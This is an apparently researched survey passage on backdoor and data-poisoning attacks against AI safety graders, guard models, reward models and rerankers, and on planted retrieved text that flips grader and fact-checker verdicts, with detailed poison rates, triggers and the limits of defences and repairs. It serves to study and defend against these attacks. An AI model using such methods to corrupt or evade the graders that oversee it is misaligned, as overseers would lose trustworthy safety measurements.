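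Other tests with full access and 10% poison suggest that the attack doesn't depend on one model. The rare word produced top scores 90.0% of the time in a grader built on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and 78.8% in one built on Llama 3 8B. The trigger also produced top scores 60.0% of the time when it was in the instruction instead of the response, and 67.5% when it was in the rubric. Someone who writes test prompts might therefore be able to activate a backdoor without controlling the candidate model.

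### A guard model that already missed 45%

The result closest to safety grading comes from a guard model with 1 billion parameters, which the paper calls Llama-3.1-1B-Guard. After the team poisoned 10% of its training data, the share of harmful prompts it passed as safe rose from 45.0% to 82.9%. The 82.9% comes from the results table, but the abstract gives 89% and another passage gives 83.9%. These figures are for prompts, not a candidate model's responses.

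Before any poisoning, the guard missed 45.0% of the harmful items in this test, so the attack accounts for 38 percentage points of the 83% missed afterwards. The paper does not explain why the baseline was so high. The guard was 92.7% accurate on clean data, so it could have missed 45% of the harmful items there too only if they made up at most 16% of that data. If it missed a smaller share there, the trigger or the choice of test items may have made the harmful content in this test harder to recognise.

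A change of this size would distort a published harm rate. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 responses were harmful, a true rate of 20%, and the grader's false-alarm rate was 2%. With this guard's missed-harm rate before poisoning, the measured harm rate would be 12.6%. After poisoning, it would fall to 5.0% if every harmful response contained the trigger.

The attack was also much better hidden than in the other graders. Accuracy on clean data barely moved, from 92.72% to 92.74%.

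Each time developers retrain a safety classifier, an attacker gets another chance to interfere. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker who influences the retraining examples can make the classifier miss harmful content.

### Pairwise graders and rerankers

Tong's team also poisoned a pairwise grader that chose between the attacker's model and Gemma-9b-it, an open model from Google. With the rare word as the trigger and full access, the attacker's win rate rose from 22.5% to 95.0%. With partial access, it fell slightly, from 27.5% to 25.0%. With minimal access, it rose from 18.8% to 31.2%, or ten more wins in 80. That increase is hard to distinguish from noise, because the attacker's win rate under a clean grader varied from 18.8% to 27.5%. The subtler triggers lowered the win rate at every level of access.

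Pairwise grading was harder to corrupt than pointwise grading, except when the most powerful attacker used the most obvious trigger. In that case, poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data was enough to produce a win rate of 98.8%.

The pairwise attack was also easy to notice. The clean grader agreed with the reference verdicts on 78.8% of ordinary comparisons, but after the full-access attack it agreed on only 53.8%, when choosing at random would produce agreement about half the time. An evaluator who checked this grader against even a small set of trusted comparisons would probably reject it.

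Another test involved a reranker, a model that ranks search results by relevance. The team poisoned 20,000 of the 200,000 passages used to train one built on BERT, a small and much older language model. On 6,980 test queries, the reranker put the attacker's document first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a clean document. A reranker can determine which documents a grader reads when the grader uses search, although it does not issue safety verdicts itself.

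The paper also estimates that poisoning 1% of Chatbot Arena's data would require an attacker to control 2,400 of its 240,000 questions and 900 of its 90,000 votes. This estimate comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it again assumes full access. The attack would affect only graders trained on those votes.

### Does a larger training set protect a grader?

*BadJudge* tested poisoning rates from 1% to 20% of a fixed-size training set, so its results can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned records matters. Souly and colleagues varied the two separately in the fine-tuning half of their study, but they tested assistants rather than graders.

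Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. They mixed the poisoned examples at random with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In one test, the trigger made the model answer in German. At all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.09% of the largest. The jailbreak also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but needed more poisoned examples than on Llama.

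For the Llama experiments, the team fitted an equation in which β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this equation, a 50% success rate requires about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly's team warn that other equations would fit the results about as well, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but these numbers illustrate how little dataset size matters.

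*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama models fine-tuned on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. The models agreed to nearly all triggered requests once there were 20 to 50 poisoned examples.

If graders behave the same way, an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the dataset, so a large training set offers less protection than it appears to. An attacker would need roughly the same number of poisoned records, perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred, for Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million records as for a company's 5,000. The larger dataset might even be easier to poison, since it usually has more contributors and each record gets less scrutiny.

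That conclusion is an inference. Souly's poisoned examples paired a request with a complete harmful answer, which gives a model more text to learn from than a one-word label. Souly also included one clean refusal for every poisoned example, which may have helped the model learn when to behave differently. The smallest poisoned set in *BadJudge* had 1,000 records, well above the range in which Souly's backdoors appeared. Nobody appears to have tested whether 50 or 100 false labels can plant a backdoor in a guard model.

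The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes after each example, and on the order of the data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate. Poison was most effective when spread throughout training. If all of it came first, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor, and if all of it came last, 100 examples worked but 20 did not. An attacker who contributes to somebody else's dataset controls neither the learning rate nor the order, but developers usually shuffle their data, which helps the attacker by spreading the poison evenly.

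### Poisoned preference data

Before *BadJudge*, researchers had already poisoned reward models, which judge text and produce scores that developers use to train other models. *GREAT* (2025) summarises attacks from 2023 and 2024 and concludes that poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model's behaviour. These attacks include a 2023 attack on reward models and a 2024 study by Rando and Tramèr, who used poisoned human feedback to plant a trigger that unlocked harmful responses of every kind. This research focused mainly on the model that learned from the scores. But a reward model does much the same job as a grader, so these attacks are early evidence that false labels can corrupt a grader.

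Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) later measured the effect on safety judgements directly in *SAFER*. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of responses from two public safety datasets, with a label marking the better response in each pair. RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The models trained on the unpoisoned data scored 92.3% and 94.9% on its safety part and about 89% on its chat part.

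The team then reversed the labels on a small share of the pairs, choosing those in which the preferred response was most clearly the safer one. The safety scores fell substantially, while the chat scores hardly changed. This attack used no trigger, so any safety test would reveal the damage, but a test of general quality would not. The attacker must control the labels and be free to choose which pairs to alter, which corresponds to full access in *BadJudge*. A dishonest annotator who receives a random batch of pairs could not select them so precisely.

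Other work suggests that these attacks have limits. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add preference pairs may need many of them to mislead the model. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned to teach two models to express a negative view of AI. The models learned to assign a higher probability to the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts.

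That gap may be less reassuring for graders than for assistants. A pairwise grader compares two finished responses without writing either, so its task is closer to the part of the test where the poison worked almost perfectly. The tasks still differ, because the models in the test had already seen those pairs in training, while a grader has to judge new ones.

A corrupted grader can also pass its errors on to other models, because developers use graders to label training data. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2026 attack that changed only the wording of a grader's rubric, not its training data. This reduced the grader's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, although it still did well on the usual benchmarks. Models trained on the resulting labels acquired the same bias, so their developers had in effect used poisoned fine-tuning data, even though nobody had tampered with the dataset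 itself.

### A parallel from security alerts

Organisations also use language models to sort security alerts. This task resembles safety grading because the serious error in both is labelling something dangerous as harmless. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two open models to label alerts as benign or malicious. Their dataset had 1,000 artificial alerts, 150 of them malicious. For the poisoned version, they added 100 malicious alerts from one user, all labelled benign.

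| Training | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 4B | That user's malicious alerts missed, Llama | That user's malicious alerts missed, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean data | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned data | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from the chosen user. They were still more than four times as accurate as the models without fine-tuning, so a security team that compared only those two versions might adopt the poisoned one. The trigger was an ordinary user name that would appear in the alerts anyway, just as a developer's name might appear in graded text.

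Even after training on correct labels, Llama missed 20% of that user's malicious alerts and Qwen3 missed 71%, so poisoning added only the remaining 29 percentage points to Qwen3's miss rate. As with the guard model in *BadJudge*, judging the effect of an attack requires the error rates both before and after it.

The accuracy figures also raise doubt about whether the attack was limited to one user. Both poisoned models scored 82.7%, and Qwen3 without fine-tuning scored 17.3%. These add up to 100%, as they would if the original Qwen3 called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models treated malicious alerts from other users, so their results can't rule this out. Overall accuracy hides such a failure when most items are harmless, as they are in many safety tests. An evaluator needs separate missed-harm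 rates for items with and without the trigger to tell a backdoor from a grader that has stopped detecting harm.

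## Can retrieved text change a grader's verdict?

Retrieved text can change a grader's verdict even when nobody has planted it. When researchers added harmless Wikipedia passages to the prompts of five safety graders, about one verdict in ten changed. Misleading text has had larger effects on fact-checking systems, where about eight planted items per claim reversed more than 40% of correct verdicts. No published study appears to have tested planted documents on a safety grader, so the size of that risk has to be inferred from these two kinds of result.

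### Where a grader meets retrieved text

When a candidate model searches the web, the pages it opens become part of its prompt, so a grader that reads the whole conversation reads them too. Developers increasingly use guard models to monitor agents this way. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) defines the guard's verdict as r = G(x, τ), where x is the agent's task and τ is the record of what it has done so far. That record normally includes web pages and files written by other people, so anyone who wrote one of those pages can put text in front of the grader without access to either model.

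Evaluators can choose how much retrieved text to show the grader. In a test of search agents, *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) gives the grader the fake document's content so that it can tell whether the agent relied on the document. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* but kept the planted pages out of the graders' prompts.

A grader can also search for evidence itself, usually to check accuracy rather than harm. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) describes graders that split a response into individual facts and check each one on the web. Search often helps. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), retrieved evidence made verdicts on factual questions more accurate for every combination of model and dataset, by 3 to 44 percentage points. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports gains of 27 to 42 points when models with search checked claims.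 But in *CaseFacts* (2026), a legal fact-checking test, unrestricted web search made the evidence slightly worse, partly because it returned cases from outside the benchmark's list.

Third, the grader may retrieve guidance, such as passages from a policy or earlier verdicts on similar content. Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2024) built *Class-RAG*, a moderation classifier with a library that developers can update without retraining the model. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) replaced the question "is this hate speech?" with "does this violate the hate speech policy?" and had their system look up the relevant passages. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that its best policy-based grader caught 95.7% of harmful items in adversarial tests.

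Published harm rates for leading models appear to come mainly from graders that apply a fixed rubric and don't search. The documents already in the transcript are therefore the most immediate concern for safety evaluation. Graders that search are more common in tests of factual accuracy, and graders that retrieve policies or past cases are more common in content moderation.

Nobody appears to have tested an attack on a grader's library of policies or verdicts. An attacker would need permission to edit the library or a way to get a false verdict stored in it, which might be possible if the system saved its own decisions. A false entry would resemble a poisoned training record, except that it would take effect without retraining. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a moderation system that retrieves past cases, and acknowledges that the system's performance depends on the accuracy, coverage, balance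 and freshness of the case library.

### Harmless passages and one verdict in ten

The main evidence on safety graders comes from *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025). Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved documents to a model's prompt. The team tested three guard models (Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4) and two general-purpose OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) prompted to act as graders.

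The first test used 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. For each query, a search tool selected five passages from English Wikipedia, and the graders labelled the query with and without them. In the second test, eight candidate models generated 54,179 responses to the queries. Each grader judged every response twice, once with the passages in the user's message and once without. Since the query and response stayed the same, a robust grader would have given the same label both times.

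| | Labelling queries | Labelling responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five graders | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips from a correct verdict to a wrong one | 72% | 64% |

Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on queries. The retrieved passages changed 24% of its verdicts, and 90% of those changes were from right to wrong. For every 1,000 harmful queries, it newly missed about 216 and newly caught about 24, so its missed-harm rate rose by about 19 percentage points. The average rise across the five graders was 7.3 points, and Llama Guard 4 accounts for roughly half of it.

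On responses, by contrast, Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three guard models. The least stable grader on responses was gpt-oss-20B, at about 15%, although it was the second most stable on queries. An evaluator therefore can't use a grader's stability on queries to predict its stability on responses.

The 64% for responses is also less certain than the 72% for queries. The responses had no reference labels, so the team checked 150 flips by hand, 30 for each grader. Flips from a correct verdict to a wrong one ranged from 10 of 30 for Llama Guard 3 to 24 of 30 for Llama Guard 4. In that small sample, the passages corrected more of Llama Guard 3's verdicts than they made wrong.

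She and colleagues conclude that added documents often make graders miss harmful responses they had previously flagged. The 64% alone doesn't establish this, because some of the wrong verdicts may be false alarms. Of the 200 flips they labelled, including 50 for harmless queries, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe. If all flips on responses split this way, about 84 verdicts in every 1,000 would change, but the measured harm rate would fall by only 0.6 percentage points because the errors would largely cancel out. They would still be serious for individual responses.

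### What makes a verdict flip

A single passage was enough to cause most of the verdict flips. Increasing the number of passages from one to ten raised the flip rate only slightly for most graders, so prompt length is probably not the main cause. However, when Llama Guard 4 labelled queries, the share of its flips that replaced a correct verdict rose from 55.1% with one passage to 94.7% with ten.

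The relevance of the retrieved passages had a modest effect that varied between graders. Replacing relevant passages with random ones lowered flip rates on responses by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five graders. On queries, random passages made three graders more stable but Llama Guard 2 and 4 less stable. A different search tool also lowered most flip rates without changing the overall pattern. An attacker might flip more verdicts by matching planted text to the topic, but even unrelated text can change a verdict.

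The team also tested 1,569 harmless queries that graders often flag by mistake. Verdicts flipped about as often as on harmful queries, around 14% of the time, but most of these flips corrected a false alarm and only a third replaced a correct verdict. The results on both sets suggest that encyclopedia text pushes graders towards "safe", making them more accurate on harmless queries and less accurate on harmful ones. The team proposes that graders may have learned to associate informational writing with safe content, or may default to "safe" when extra text makes the task harder, but it tested neither explanation.

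Flip rates also depended on which candidate model wrote the response. Responses from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in gpt-oss-20B. Such uneven errors can distort comparisons between candidates, especially when only one of them searches, because only its transcripts would contain retrieved text.

Two general remedies helped little. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on responses. The smaller gpt-oss-20B used up its token allowance while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. The team also told the graders in their prompts to ignore any retrieved documents in the user's message. This reduced flips on responses for all five graders, but on queries for only three. It also raised the share of harmful flips on queries for four of the five, so the prompt prevented some useful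 corrections as well as errors.

The search tool in this study chose passages only for their match to the query, and nobody wrote them to influence a grader. The flip rates therefore measure ordinary instability, which an attacker could try to exploit. Researchers could measure the added effect of adversarial text by repeating the test with passages that falsely describe the requested content as harmless, and comparing the results with those for true passages of the same length on the same subject. They would not need to train any models.

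According to *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), the vendor TypeSafe warns customers that its grader, Jev, becomes less accurate as irrelevant text is added and that adversarial text can change its answers. TypeSafe gives no measurements of either effect. It also publishes a recommended list of questions for Jev to answer about each input, so an attacker can read what the grader will check for.

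### Planted sentences in relevant documents

Attacks on relevance graders offer some evidence about deliberate manipulation, though these graders score how well a passage answers a search query, not whether it is safe. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as graders that scored passages from 0 to 3. In their setup, the attacker could add a passage to the collection but had no access to the grader.

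| Passage | GPT-4o, scored 3 | GPT-4o, scored 2 or 3 | Llama 3.1, scored 3 | Llama 3.1, scored 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, with one unrelated sentence added | 53.2% | 97.9% | 22.6% | 59.5% |
| Relevant, with two unrelated sentences added | 55.7% | 99.0% | 13.2% | 61.6% |
| Unrelated, with the query added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Adding a query's words to an unrelated passage almost never made either grader rate it as relevant. Passages that were already relevant kept high scores when they contained an unrelated sentence, even a hateful one. Tamber and Lin count these high scores as successful attacks, but many are defensible because a passage with one irrelevant sentence can still answer the query. The experiment shows that a document with a high relevance score can contain irrelevant or hateful text, which is a weaker finding than a grader rating an irrelevant document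 as relevant.

This still matters for graders that rely on a relevance model to choose their documents. When the added sentence came first, five search models ranked the altered passages in their top five results 33% to 66% of the time. An attacker could hide a false claim in an otherwise useful document and expect it to pass a relevance check. An attacker with access to the ranking model's training data could do so more directly, as *BadJudge* showed by poisoning a reranker. Trained classifiers and a more carefully prompted GPT-4o often failed to detect the added sentences, so a second relevance check would be a weak defence.

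### Fact-checkers that read planted evidence

A fact-checking system is closer to a safety grader because it reads a claim and returns a verdict. He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked two such systems, DEFAME and InFact, in *Fact2Fiction*. Both systems break a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each one and combine the results. The team tested each system on real claims that professional fact-checkers had labelled, keeping only those the system judged correctly before the attack (269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact).

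Each claim had its own fixed collection of evidence, averaging 823 items from web searches. The attacker could add items but could not see the system's internals or change existing evidence. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker added about eight items per claim, each limited to 30 words.

These eight items reversed the verdict on 42.4% of claims for DEFAME and 46.0% for InFact. Wrong verdicts of any kind, including "not enough evidence", made up 55.8% for DEFAME and 65.3% for InFact. Planted text was 1% of the collection, but the search step raised it to 64.8% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved. For InFact the share was only 25.4%, yet the attack worked slightly better, so planted evidence doesn't have to outnumber genuine evidence to change a verdict.

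The effect of the planted text depended largely on its content. Items that instructed the system to return a given verdict reversed 19.3% of DEFAME's verdicts and 16.1% of InFact's, barely more than the 17.8% and 14.6% reversed by items that only asserted the wrong conclusion. Items that looked like evidence on the specific points in dispute were more than twice as effective. Some of the reversals from the cruder attacks may be ordinary variation, because the team ran the models at a setting that lets answers differ between runs.

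The attacker could also read the explanation the system had published with its original verdict. Using that explanation to decide what to target raised the success rate by 7.8 points for DEFAME and 12.4 points for InFact. An evaluator who publishes a grader's explanations for each item on a reusable benchmark might help an attacker in the same way, but readers need those explanations to check the grader's work.

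He et al. tested three defences at the 1% rate. Rewording the claim before checking reduced the attack's success rate to 39.4% for both systems. Removing suspiciously tight clusters of evidence reduced it to about 26%. Screening for unnatural wording looked unpromising because the planted items read as naturally as the genuine ones.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. The team placed the items directly in the evidence collection, so the items did not have to rank in a live search engine. In the main experiment, both fact-checkers ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The attacker also knew each claim in advance. With a public safety benchmark whose prompts never change, an attacker might know the prompts in advance, but would still have to guess how a new candidate model would respond to them.

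### How often do models believe a planted document?

A planted document works only if the system retrieves it and the model then accepts it. Studies of question answering often test only part of this process. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that the document is retrieved. Without a defence, the model endorsed the planted claim in 27.5% of cases on average, ranging from 8.2% on general questions to 62.0% on scientific claims.

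In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) included the search step and planted one document per question. The models gave the attacker's answer 61% to 91% of the time. However, the search covered only a small sample of each collection, and for one dataset this meant 115 to 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million. Success was lowest, at 61% to 63%, on the dataset with the largest sample (9,139 passages). In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used full collections and planted ten documents per question. They report average success rates across seven defences of 61.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. An attack can therefore succeed in a collection of millions, at least with ten documents aimed at a known question.

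Newer models differ greatly in how often they recommend what planted pages promote. Chen and colleagues (a different group from the Class-RAG developers) tested 13 models as search agents on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three real search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. The share of attacks that led the model to recommend it ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

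Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product more often when more seemingly independent sources agreed, in 39% of cases with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or changing the pages' position in the results made little difference. Hidden instructions again did worse than false evidence, succeeding on the same model in 2.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for made-up facts hidden in the same places.

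These rates are for question answering and do not estimate how often retrieved text would change a safety grader's verdict. In question answering, the retrieved documents are supposed to supply the answer, so a model that relies on them is working as intended. A safety grader also has the response and a rubric, and many of its verdicts do not depend on outside facts. For example, no web page should affect whether a response contains an explicit threat. As with implanted beliefs, false evidence seems more likely to change a verdict that depends on a fact, such as whether instructions would work.

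### Defences at grading time

Most available defences either limit what the grader reads or try to change how it treats that text. Few studies have tested a defence on a grader under attack.

| Defence | Tests on graders | Tests on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot of the evidence | Attack succeeded when the snapshot already contained poison | No attack test |
| Allowlist of sources | In use, but with no attack test | No attack test |
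| Grading with and without retrieved text | Five safety graders, harmless text only | No attack test |
| Telling the model to ignore or distrust retrieved text | Five safety graders, harmless text only | Partly effective against attacks |
| Keeping raw documents from the model that answers | No test | Highly effective, with many refusals |

With a fixed snapshot, the evaluator stores the search results once and reuses them for every candidate model. *Retrieved but Not Read* does this so that all its models receive the same results. A snapshot prevents an attacker from changing the evidence later, and it lets other people inspect exactly what the grader read. But it also preserves any poison present when it was taken, and its evidence becomes outdated. The collections in *Fact2Fiction* were also fixed, but this did not protect the fact-checkers from poisoned items already in them.

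An allowlist restricts the grader to approved sources. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a grader with web access that is told to open only the addresses its developers supply. This is weaker than a technical block, because the model might not follow the instruction. An allowlist would exclude the unknown sites that Chen and colleagues imitated, but if it included Wikipedia, well-timed edits there could still reach the grader. *AdversaRiskQA* avoids searching by grading against facts that its developers checked in advance, which is practical only when they know what the responses will be about.

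An evaluator can measure the influence of retrieved text by grading each response with and without it, as She and colleagues did. This requires no human labels or knowledge of the poison. A person could then review only the responses whose verdicts differ, about 84 in every 1,000 at the average flip rate for responses. The method misses cases where the grader is wrong both times, and it doubles the amount of grading.

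Comparing verdicts with and without the retrieved text is less useful for graders that need that text. An agent's action may look harmless until the grader reads the file that the agent sent to a stranger. For graders that search, the two verdicts often disagree because the evidence worked as intended, since search can raise accuracy by more than 40 points. A better test for these graders would remove one source at a time and check whether the verdict changes, but an attacker with several agreeing pages could still pass it.

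Marking retrieved text as data means separating it from the grader's instructions and telling the model not to obey anything inside it. This defends against planted instructions, which were the weaker attack on fact-checkers and search agents, but it does not help the grader judge which of the remaining claims are true. Broader warnings to question and compare sources only partly protected the search agents. In Chen and colleagues' tests, such a warning lowered the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

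Yu and colleagues found that models could detect a contradiction between documents and still repeat the planted claim. On two datasets, a prompt to look for contradictions reduced the share of planted claims that models endorsed from 34% to 24%. A separate check that first classified the documents as safe or dangerous reduced it to 10%, and the team's own system reduced it to 0%. In that system, one model extracts individual claims from the documents, others compare and approve them, and the model that writes the answer never receives the original text. Across all five datasets, the system endorsed 2.1% of planted claims, compared with 27.5% without a defence.

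With this protection, the system declined to answer 40% of questions even when no poison was present. A grader that withheld its verdict that often would leave many responses for people to label, and the measured harm rate could be biased if it withheld verdicts on harmful responses more often than on harmless ones. Several planted documents that supported one another also got past the system's comparison step 70.3% of the time. Aggressive filtering can reduce accuracy too. One filter that Jung and colleagues tested deleted 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy without any attack fell from 29.1% to 5.8% on questions that the model could answer only from retrieved text.

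Checking retrieved statements for accuracy would not solve the problem either, because a true statement can mislead. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes attacks that add one such statement to medical and cybersecurity cases. A model acting as a grader checked whether the source supported the statement and, separately, tried to identify the addition. In 83.1% of the audited successful attacks in medicine and 90.9% in cybersecurity, the grader found the statement supported and failed to identify it as the addition.

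## Can poison be removed from a grader or detected in it?

Developers can sometimes remove or detect poison, but no published method does either reliably. Averaging the weights of two poisoned graders removed a backdoor from pointwise scoring but left about half of its effect in pairwise grading. A search for triggers in finished models ranked the planted trigger first in half of the tests, even though the researchers had put it on the list of candidates. Human checks don't require knowing the trigger, but they easily miss one that appears rarely.

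### Three repairs for a poisoned grader

In *BadJudge*, Tong and colleagues tried to repair the graders they had poisoned. They report repairs only for graders triggered by a rare word, so nobody knows how well these methods work against the two subtler triggers.

The simplest repair changes only the prompt. The team showed the grader five examples of grading with the reasoning written out, hoping it would follow the reasoning instead of the trigger. Another repair continues fine-tuning on clean records, because models tend to forget what later training doesn't reinforce. The last repair averages the weights of two graders.

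In the table, the mean and top scores come from the pointwise graders and the attacker's win rate from the pairwise ones.

| Attacker's access | Repair | Mean score | Top scores | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | None | 2.33 | 1.25% | 31.2% |
| Minimal | Worked examples | 3.24 | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Minimal | Clean fine-tuning | 2.46 | 2.5% | Not reported |
| Minimal | Weight averaging | 2.38 | 1.25% | 46.2% |
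| Partial | None | 2.96 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Partial | Worked examples | 1.59 | 0% | 27.5% |
| Partial | Clean fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0% | Not reported |
| Partial | Weight averaging | 1.60 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full | None | 4.90 | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Full | Worked examples | 4.65 | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Full | Clean fine-tuning | 2.79 | 6.25% | Not reported |
| Full | Weight averaging | 1.62 | 0% | 58.8% |

Under full access, clean fine-tuning removed nearly all the top scores, but the mean score was still 2.79, compared with 1.51 for a grader that was never poisoned. This repair also requires records that the developer trusts, and a developer with enough of them could train a new grader instead.

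The worked examples did little against the strongest attack. In pairwise grading, they raised the poisoned grader's agreement with the reference verdicts on ordinary comparisons from 53.8% to 85.0%, above the clean grader's 78.8%, but the attacker's model still won 93.8% of the time. With the examples, the poisoned grader would therefore pass the routine accuracy test that would otherwise have exposed it.

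### Why averaging may dilute a backdoor

Weight averaging combines two graders that a developer fine-tuned from the same base model:

θ_merged = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two graders, and α sets the share that comes from the first. Tong's team used α = 0.5 to merge a pointwise grader with a pairwise one, both of them poisoned. If fine-tuning moved the base model's weights θ₀ by δ_A in one grader and δ_B in the other, the merged weights are

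θ_merged = θ₀ + ½δ_A + ½δ_B

Averaging therefore halves any change that only one grader learned, but keeps a change that both learned in the same way. A backdoor may stop working at half strength, while the ability to grade survives because the two graders largely share it. Tong and colleagues take a similar explanation from earlier research on merged models, but don't measure it in their own graders. Going by the formula, averaging could fail if both graders were trained on the same poisoned records, because they could learn the same backdoor and the merged grader would then keep it.

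For the pointwise grader under full access, merging cut the rate of top scores from 93.8% to zero and returned the mean score almost to its clean level. This fits the claim in the paper's abstract that merging reduces backdoor success to "near 0%" while keeping leading performance, but the results for the pairwise grader do not. There, the attacker's win rate fell from 95.0% to 58.8%, but an unpoisoned grader gave the same model a win rate of 22.5%, so half of the attack's effect remained. The merged pairwise grader also agreed with the reference verdicts on only 56.2% of ordinary comparisons, barely more than before merging.

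Under minimal access, averaging did not help. The mean pointwise score went from 2.33 to 2.38, and the pairwise win rate rose from 31.2% to 46.2%, or 12 extra wins in 80 comparisons. Chance could just barely explain those extra wins. The results also include no merger of two clean graders, so averaging itself may have made the grader favour this candidate model.

Merging two graders takes almost no computing once both are trained, and Tong's team trained each one in about five hours on four processors. That is little enough computing for a developer to try merging on a pointwise grader, but they would still have to test the result.

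### Can clean data make a backdoor stronger?

Adding clean records can do harm. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data made a backdoor much stronger, although Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data made little difference.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't show it. The team instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and each request for a list included the same first name. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, in response to requests that lacked the name. After training on the mixture, the model gave German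 answers to 72.0% of prompts that contained the name and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra training did not cause the change.

The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. The team fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on a scoring rule, under a prompt that asked for cheating. Under the same prompt, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before fine-tuning. When the poison made up only 20% of a training set of the same size, the rate was 15.7%.

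Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the behaviour and mostly links it to the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, correct that mistake and leave the trigger as the explanation. The share of the behaviour that the model then shows when it sees the trigger is

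L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + s·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and s measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (s = 0) changes nothing. The experiments broadly agree. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model never answered in German.

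Clarke's team did not test graders, but a poisoned grader's training set is usually the kind of mixture that strengthened these backdoors, with a few poisoned records among many clean ones in the same format. The clean 90% of the data in *BadJudge* may have helped the attack. The effect of mixing matters most to a developer checking records from an outside contributor. A trial grader fine-tuned on those records alone might behave normally, but the same records could still create a backdoor when added to the main dataset. Fine-tuning the trial grader on the full mixture would be a better test.

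One of the experiments used false labels, as an attack on a grader would. The team taught a small image classifier to read the digits 0 to 4 as "7" whenever they carried a white patch. The patch nearly always worked on those digits, with or without clean data. On the other digits, which were never poisoned, it worked 9.8% of the time at first and 60.5% after the team added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4. If graders behave similarly, false labels on one kind of harmful content could be enough to plant a trigger for that content, and clean records might help the trigger work on other kinds.

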